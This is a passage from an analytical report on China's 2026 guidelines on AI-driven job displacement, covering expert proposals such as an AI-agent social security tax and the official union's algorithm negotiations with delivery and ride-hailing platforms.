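Most of the published reaction came from state media and experts at state institutions, and it was favourable. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarised the tasks and stressed job creation. Zhang and Fan saw the guidelines as an attempt to move from reacting to layoffs towards preventing them. The risk assessments and the buffer period are meant to do this, but both are weak in practice, and most of the definite help in the guidelines still begins after someone has lost a job.

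Yicai Global collected scholars' comments on the subject from around that time. Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's Central Party School, compared the present with the "Engels' pause", the decades of the early Industrial Revolution when British output grew much faster than wages. Wang regarded it as temporary and blamed the economic relations around the technology, not the technology itself. But a temporary phase that lasts for decades can take up most of a person's working life.

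Cai told the 2026 Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, that the effect of AI on employment was still highly uncertain, and that China should prepare its institutions before it felt the impact. Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, wanted a stronger social security system to give people a stable income while they changed jobs.

Commentators outside the official media had already questioned enforcement when the courts began to rule on AI dismissals. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reported that users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, thought employers had little to fear because many workers avoid arbitration, which they find tedious and worry will put off future employers if there is a record of it. The users also said that a company that loses pays only the severance it already owed. In fact, the law doubles the severance for unlawful dismissal, but the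 users are right that many workers never bring a claim. The problem is greater under the October guidelines, which give workers no new claim to bring.

The provinces and ministries are to carry out the guidelines according to local conditions, as Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) noted. The General Office gave them no deadline, and by early December the guidelines had been public for only six weeks. Much of the guidelines' effect depends on how local authorities define a large blow to employment and whether they reward companies that offer a buffer period. For example, a city that requires advance notice from companies receiving AI subsidies could give employers a stronger reason to comply than the central text does.

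### Proposals that the government has not adopted

Several experts had called for stronger measures. In its July report on the port and the programmer, Workers' Daily also interviewed Li Chang'an, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Li wanted companies to report the expected effect on employment before they replaced people with AI on a large scale. The October guidelines are much narrower. Officials assess certain projects, and most companies don't have to submit a report. Li also proposed permanent monitoring and separate statistics on technological unemployment, and the survey in the guidelines is fairly close to this.

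Lou Yu, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that the European Union already requires companies to assess the effect on their workforce before they use AI for personnel decisions, layoffs or replacing jobs. This overstates European law. The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk when it helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, but a program is not high-risk merely because it replaces a clerk. Lou also said that California uses subsidies and tax relief to encourage companies to transfer staff internally.

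Zhang Yanhua of the China University of Labor Relations proposed that companies negotiate with the union before any large AI upgrade and give priority to internal transfers and training. Companies that dismissed people without taking these steps would owe higher severance, whereas the buffer period is voluntary. A company could calculate this cost in advance, which it might find easier to accept than the present uncertainty about whether a court will find a dismissal lawful.

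Other proposals concern the income of people who have lost their jobs. The New York Times reported that Liu Qingfeng, a technology entrepreneur and member of the National People's Congress, called for a government-led "AI-unemployment insurance programme". Zhang Yanhua suggested a special procedure for recognising technological unemployment, with simpler claims, somewhat higher benefits and longer payments for people in training. If a scheme covered only people who lost their jobs because of AI, officials would have to establish why each person lost the job, and employers often have several reasons. Raising benefits for all unemployed people would avoid that problem but cost more.

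Several experts in the Workers' Daily report also recommended personal training accounts like those in Singapore. The government would regularly pay into each worker's account, and the worker would choose the course. Under the October guidelines, local governments mostly organise the training. They can match courses to what employers request, but a worker who wants to leave a declining local industry might be better off with an account.

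According to Lawfare, Cai argued in February 2026 that AI would match or surpass human intelligence in the not-too-distant future and increasingly replace all human jobs. Cai said China should therefore spend more on social protection and explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In June Cai called for incentives and penalties to steer AI towards helping workers, as Yonnex Li (2026) reported in *China urged to steer AI toward job creation with incentives, penalties*. The General Office's guidelines include some incentives, such as the special loans, but no penalties for replacing workers.

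Wang and Wu published their own proposal ten days after the guidelines came out. They suggested that China explore an "AI-agent social security tax" (智能体社保税) on companies that replace labour on a large scale. The tax would fund unemployment benefits, training and pensions, and make companies bear part of the cost that they now pass on to others. Wang and Wu advised against a charge for each agent, which a company could avoid by merging ten agents into one. They would base the tax on changes in profits, value added and total wages, and reward companies that created jobs or found new posts for their staff.

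They presented the tax as an idea that needs more study, and warned that it could tax companies twice or discourage useful innovation. It would also be hard to target accurately. Suppose a company's value added stays at 100 million yuan a year while its wage bill falls from 40 million to 30 million. A 10% levy on the fall in wages would raise 1 million yuan. But the wage bill would also fall if the company had moved the work to a subcontractor, and a new competitor that had used AI from the start would pay nothing, because it never had staff to replace.

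## Can the official union enforce what its newspaper asks for?

The ACFTU can get large platforms to negotiate and sign agreements, but it has little power of its own to make them accept terms they dislike. In 2026 it reached agreements with 18 freight, ride-hailing, food-delivery and courier companies, covering more than 25 million workers by its own count. Nobody independent appears to have measured whether those workers now earn more or work fewer hours.

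The June editorial demands that algorithm rules be void unless they have been negotiated. A court could apply this by checking whether talks had taken place. But workers would gain only if the people negotiating for them could get better terms, so the federation's strength matters.

### What a union can and cannot do

A company union's strongest legal tool is the collective contract. Under the Labour Contract Law, the union negotiates a draft with the employer on matters such as pay, hours, leave and safety, and the staff or their congress must approve it. The company files the contract with the labour authorities, and it takes effect if they do not object within 15 days. The company's individual contracts may not then offer workers less than the collective contract does. If the company breaks the collective contract and talks fail, the union can take the dispute to arbitration and then to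 court.

The union's right to object to a dismissal is weaker, although it helped the cashier in Yantai. Union federations at county level and above also provide legal aid. In May 2025 the ACFTU, the Supreme People's Court, the top prosecutors' office and four other bodies issued joint guidelines on protecting workers. People's Daily (2025) reported that they agreed to share information, provide legal aid, coordinate inspections and build one-stop centres for labour disputes.

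It is unclear how much of this applies to platform workers who are not employees. Xu and Mias (2024), in *La promotion ambivalente de la négociation collective dans les plateformes de livraison*, point out that the rules on collective bargaining refer to "staff" (职工), a word from the planned economy that may not include a freelance courier. They also cite a 2020 warning by the law professor Ban Xiaohui that self-employed people who bargain together over prices may be suspected of breaking competition law. Jiangsu province dealt with part of the problem in 2023 by giving platform workers a right to collective consultation whether or not they are employees. Elsewhere, a platform could argue that its agreement with couriers is not a collective contract.

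Chinese unions also lack a protected right to strike, which was removed from the constitution in 1982. Striking is not in itself a crime, but organisers have no legal protection against dismissal, and the police can treat a protest as a breach of public order. The Trade Union Law requires the union to speak for the workers during a stoppage and also to help the employer resume work. When talks fail, a Chinese union can complain to officials or the press, but it lacks the threat of a strike that unions elsewhere can use.

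Workers dissatisfied with the official union, the ACFTU, cannot form a rival one, so it does not risk losing members to a competitor if it bargains badly. China has not ratified the International Labour Organization's conventions on freedom of association, as Popov noted in *China and International Labor Standards* (2022).

### From 52 riders to 25 million workers

The early agreements in food delivery were mostly small. Xu and Mias collected every case of collective bargaining in the industry that Chinese public media had described in enough detail between 2019 and 2023, and found ten. One, in Quanzhou, covered 52 riders. The platforms usually left the talks to franchisees, the local companies that recruit and manage riders for them. Franchisees can pay a bonus in hot weather but cannot change the software that sets delivery deadlines.

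The exception was Ele.me, Alibaba's food-delivery service. In July 2023, Ele.me and 175 rider delegates signed a collective contract that covered about 3 million couriers. The basic fee for a delivery would depend on local consumer prices, the distance and the difficulty of the route, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Ele.me enhances welfare benefits for 3 million delivery workers* (2023).

In April 2025, Ele.me signed China's first agreement on delivery algorithms, which has 33 clauses and covers Shanghai. Nine rider representatives raised questions about pay. Huanqiu reported that one question was whether riders should earn the same for carrying an oversized order up the stairs of an old building as for taking it up in a lift.

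A national agreement followed in September 2025, in which 11 negotiators represented more than 4 million riders. Ele.me had received nearly 10,000 suggestions beforehand and sorted them into 217 issues. By its own count, reported in Huanqiu's *征集响应万条建议、普惠超400万城市骑士*, it had worked out solutions to 72 and was gradually making improvements on another 136.

By mid-September, other companies had also signed, including the ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 and the courier companies YTO and J&T, according to People's Daily. By early November, 15 of the 16 platforms on the federation's list had finished their talks. Meituan's Hebei branch held three rounds of talks and signed the minutes with seven riders, according to China Daily's *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* (2025). The branch agreed to pay half the pension contributions of riders who earned enough in three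 months out of six. Signed minutes may be harder to enforce than a contract.

In 2026 the ACFTU raised its target to 18 platforms. It held 68 meetings to hear workers' complaints before the talks, Legal Daily reported. The federation has not singled out the terms at JD.com, which also delivers food. But JD.com announced a trial in 25 cities without fines for late deliveries, according to City News Service, a Shanghai news site.

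### What changed for couriers and drivers

Wang Hailong, a deputy head of the ACFTU's rights department, listed the main results at a press conference on 26 November, which People's Daily Online covered. The table's last column gives the main uncertainty about each result.

| Company | What it agreed to | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan and Alibaba's Taobao Flash Shopping, which works with Ele.me | No more fines for late deliveries | Whether losing points costs riders as much |
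| Didi and T3 | The local hourly minimum wage is written into the agreement | Which hours count |
| Huolala (freight) | Overall commission of about 9% | The previous rate, and whether fares will fall |
| SF (courier) | 30 days' notice of major changes to dispatching, pricing or assessment | Whether workers can stop a change |
| T3 | An answer to drivers' appeals within 72 hours | Whether a driver can still work in the meantime |

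Some of these terms go beyond the draft platform-work measures. SF's 30 days' notice is much longer than the seven days in the draft. But T3's 72 hours would be too slow, because the draft gives companies 48. Government guidance has asked platforms to respect the minimum wage since 2021, so Didi and T3 mainly turned an existing policy into a written commitment.

Riders have probably noticed the end of late fines more than any other change. Meituan now takes points off for lateness and adds them for punctuality. A rider whose score falls too low has to take a training course or stop receiving orders for a time. Yicai reported that freelance riders at Taobao Flash Shopping start with 70 points, lose at most two for a late order and earn a bonus above 75. Points are better than fines for riders who are occasionally late, because they can earn the points back on other deliveries. Riders who are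 often late could be worse off, since an afternoon without orders may cost them more than several small fines.

Meituan began testing a points system in Quanzhou in December 2024 and announced on 26 August 2025 that it would abolish the fines by the end of that year, so the talks of 2026 did not cause this change. The federation's earlier campaign may have helped, and Ele.me promised in its 2025 agreement to phase out late penalties.

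But officials were also pressing the platforms. Shanghai's market regulator told city legislators in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026) that it and several other city departments had pushed three food-delivery platforms to improve their algorithms in 2025. The city's union federation took part. In February 2026 the human resources ministry and six other departments gave formal guidance to 16 companies, including Meituan and Didi, according to *China Issues Labor Guidance for Platform Firms to Protect Workers' Rights* (2026) on the Hunan provincial government's website. The published record doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the union.

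There is some evidence that the software has changed. Liu Xiaodong, an Ele.me team leader in Chengdu who attended the September 2025 talks, said the system now automatically files a request to excuse the rider when a restaurant is running late. The same article, *Algorithm Negotiations Safeguard Safety and Fairness for Gig Workers*, carried by the broker Tiger Brokers, reports Huolala's claim that cases of dangerous cargo and unauthorised passengers fell by 30% after it changed its algorithm. A Shanghai traffic police officer told City News Service that accidents and violations involving riders had declined under the new delivery algorithm. Meituan called the results of its own trial stable.

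None of this evidence concerns pay or hours, and most of it comes from the companies. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong did fieldwork among drivers in four cities and found a gap between official rules and what platforms do, but they did not test the agreements. No published figures appear to show how hourly earnings, working time or account bans changed after a company signed an agreement.

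Such figures would not be hard to produce. Meituan dropped its fines in some cities before others, so a researcher with its records could compare riders' earnings in the two groups of cities.

Yicai's *18家重点平台企业完成算法协商 覆盖新就业形态劳动者逾2500万人* (2026) reported that the federation would do more to monitor compliance and evaluate the results. On 2 December the federation set up a 49-member committee, including 12 drivers and couriers, to support the talks. The committee's four industry groups will study algorithms and assess the agreements, and its worker members are to watch whether companies carry them out, Workers' Daily reported. The committee also includes specialists in platform algorithms, the kind of technical help Ban had recommended. It could make the union's negotiators better informed, but it is an advisory body that the federation appoints, so its assessments will not be independent.

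### Who bargains for the workers?

Company unions depend on the employer. Under the Trade Union Law, the company pays the wages of full-time union officers, although the law also extends their employment contracts by the length of their term. A union chair who also speaks for the company is in a poor position to oppose it. At Ele.me, Xiao Shuixian is both the company's Party secretary and the chair of its union. After the national agreement, China Daily quoted Xiao, as union chair, expressing the "respect and gratitude" of Taobao Flash Shopping and Ele.me to the riders.

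The riders who take part in negotiations may also be close to management. Some in the Shanghai talks had risen from delivery work to run a delivery station, and the platform's own union chooses the workers' representatives.

Xu and Mias found little independent bargaining in their ten cases. Local union federations, not riders, started all the talks, sometimes together with Party committees and labour departments. Five of the ten agreements merely collected provisions from existing laws and regulations. Xu and Mias attribute this to how the state rewards officials. Local leaders compete for promotion partly on how many collective contracts are signed and how many workers they cover, so they have much more reason to get a contract signed than to care what is in it.

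Some of the agreements did contain new benefits. In Bengbu, three franchisees accepted a yearly pay rise of 5%. In Chifeng, riders had to work every day of the month to receive their full base pay of about 2,000 yuan, and lost 50 yuan for each day off. The agreement there let couples keep their base pay when they were absent if both partners were riders and they had children.

The study relies on cases that public media chose to report, which were probably better than average, and it ends before the national campaign on algorithms. Xu and Mias thought more highly of Ele.me's 2023 agreement, because the platform itself negotiated and the contract covered riders whatever their employment status.

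The federation still measures its progress mainly by how many workers its agreements cover. The totals it announced in November 2026 almost exactly matched its August forecast. Reaching the target shows that the federation can organise talks on a very large scale, but an agreement can cover a rider without raising their earnings. The total may also count some people twice, since many drivers and riders use more than one app.

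If the government adopted Zhang's proposal without changing who represents the workers, platforms would have a strong reason to get the union's signature but no new reason to improve their offer. The rule could even help platforms, because a driver who challenged a pay formula in court would have to explain why it was unfair when the union had already agreed to it.

### Stability and access to the state

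China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that monitored workers' rights until 2025, was one of the federation's main critics. It argued in *The Platform Economy* that the federation had failed to organise platform workers or start collective consultation, even though the government had been trying to regulate platforms since 2021. The later campaign partly addresses the complaint about consultation. The federation reported 10.7 million platform workers in its unions in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *All-China Federation of Trade Unions* (2026). *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (Zou, 2026) reports that it wants to add at least 7.5 million more by 2030. Even then, its unions would include fewer than a quarter of the roughly 84 million people in new forms of employment.

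A more basic criticism is that the federation puts social stability before workers' interests. Its own joint guidelines of May 2025 give this some support, because they name workforce and social stability among their aims. When riders do strike, the authorities often respond with force. Xu and Mias used China Labour Bulletin's records of 156 food delivery strikes between 2016 and 2023. Of the only 24 strikes whose outcome is known, nine ended in police repression and seven in negotiations. Stability and workers' interests do not always conflict, because better pay also prevents strikes. They conflict when workers could win more by causing disruption, and the law then expects the union to help end the stoppage.

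Defenders of the federation reply that by working inside the state, it gets results an outside union could not. The federation issued the guidelines for the talks jointly with the human resources ministry and two employers' organisations. The central opinions published in April 2026 also require platforms to agree to negotiate when a union asks and to supply the information needed for the talks, as The Next Web reported. An independent union would have to organise riders before it could put pressure on a company the size of Meituan. That would be very difficult because, by Xu and Mias's account, more than a fifth of riders leave each month on average.

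Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University, told Yicai that the federation had solved this problem by working through industry-wide unions, which are stronger and more representative than a union inside one platform. They are also less dependent on any one employer. Yan sees the talks as a flexible supplement to the law and a way to prevent disputes, and hopes other platforms will copy the terms to attract workers.

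The federation's official connections explain how it got 18 companies to negotiate, but they also make it dependent on what the government wants. Officials had their own reasons to oppose late fines, which encourage riders to run red lights. Local unions may be reluctant to act without instructions. The Shanghai federation admitted in an account of its own model that unions had wanted to help platform workers but had not dared to try anything new without specific guidance.

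This is a bad sign for the editorial's other demands. The talks cover four industries, all platform work. The ACFTU has announced no similar campaign for office workers whose employers copy their know-how or replace them with AI. A union that tried to slow the use of AI in offices would be working against the government's targets for adopting it.

### The closure of China Labour Bulletin

China Labour Bulletin announced on 12 June 2025 that it was closing. Han Dongfang, a former railway worker who took part in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had founded it in 1994. The organisation cited financial difficulties, according to *Chinese Labor Rights Group Led by Former Tiananmen Protest Leader Closes* (The New York Times, 2025).

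Some observers doubted that money fully explained the closure. The group received funding from foundations outside China. Its announcement came shortly after the authorities had opened a national security investigation into six people and one organisation suspected of "colluding with a foreign country", according to Radio Free Asia's *China labor rights group shuts down in latest setback for civil society* (2025). The authorities did not name the organisation. Three weeks earlier, Han had written about continuing the work. He told Taiwanese media that the closure was his own decision and that he would stay in Hong Kong. HKDC, an advocacy group for democracy in Hong Kong, said it was unclear whether the closure and the investigation were connected.

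The Independent reported that the group kept a database of strikes, protests and workplace accidents that journalists and academics relied on. According to China Unofficial Archives, it also published maps of strikes and injuries, interviews with workers and union officials, and research on union reform. The data were far from complete. For example, the outcomes of most of the food-delivery strikes are unknown. But the data came from outside both the union and the companies, and included conflicts that neither had much reason to publicise.

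Other independent evidence is also harder to find. Xu collected 212 Beijing judgments on labour claims in food delivery from June 2017 to August 2021 and found that workers had won only six. Most of the judgments since then are not public. Researchers can still interview drivers, and Chinese newspapers, including Workers' Daily, print individual complaints. These sources can show that a problem exists, such as an impossible delivery route, but not whether such problems have become rarer across the country. A fall in strikes would have been one sign that riders were satisfied with the new agreements, but the database that Xu and Mias used stopped three months before Ele.me signed the first national agreement on algorithms in food delivery.
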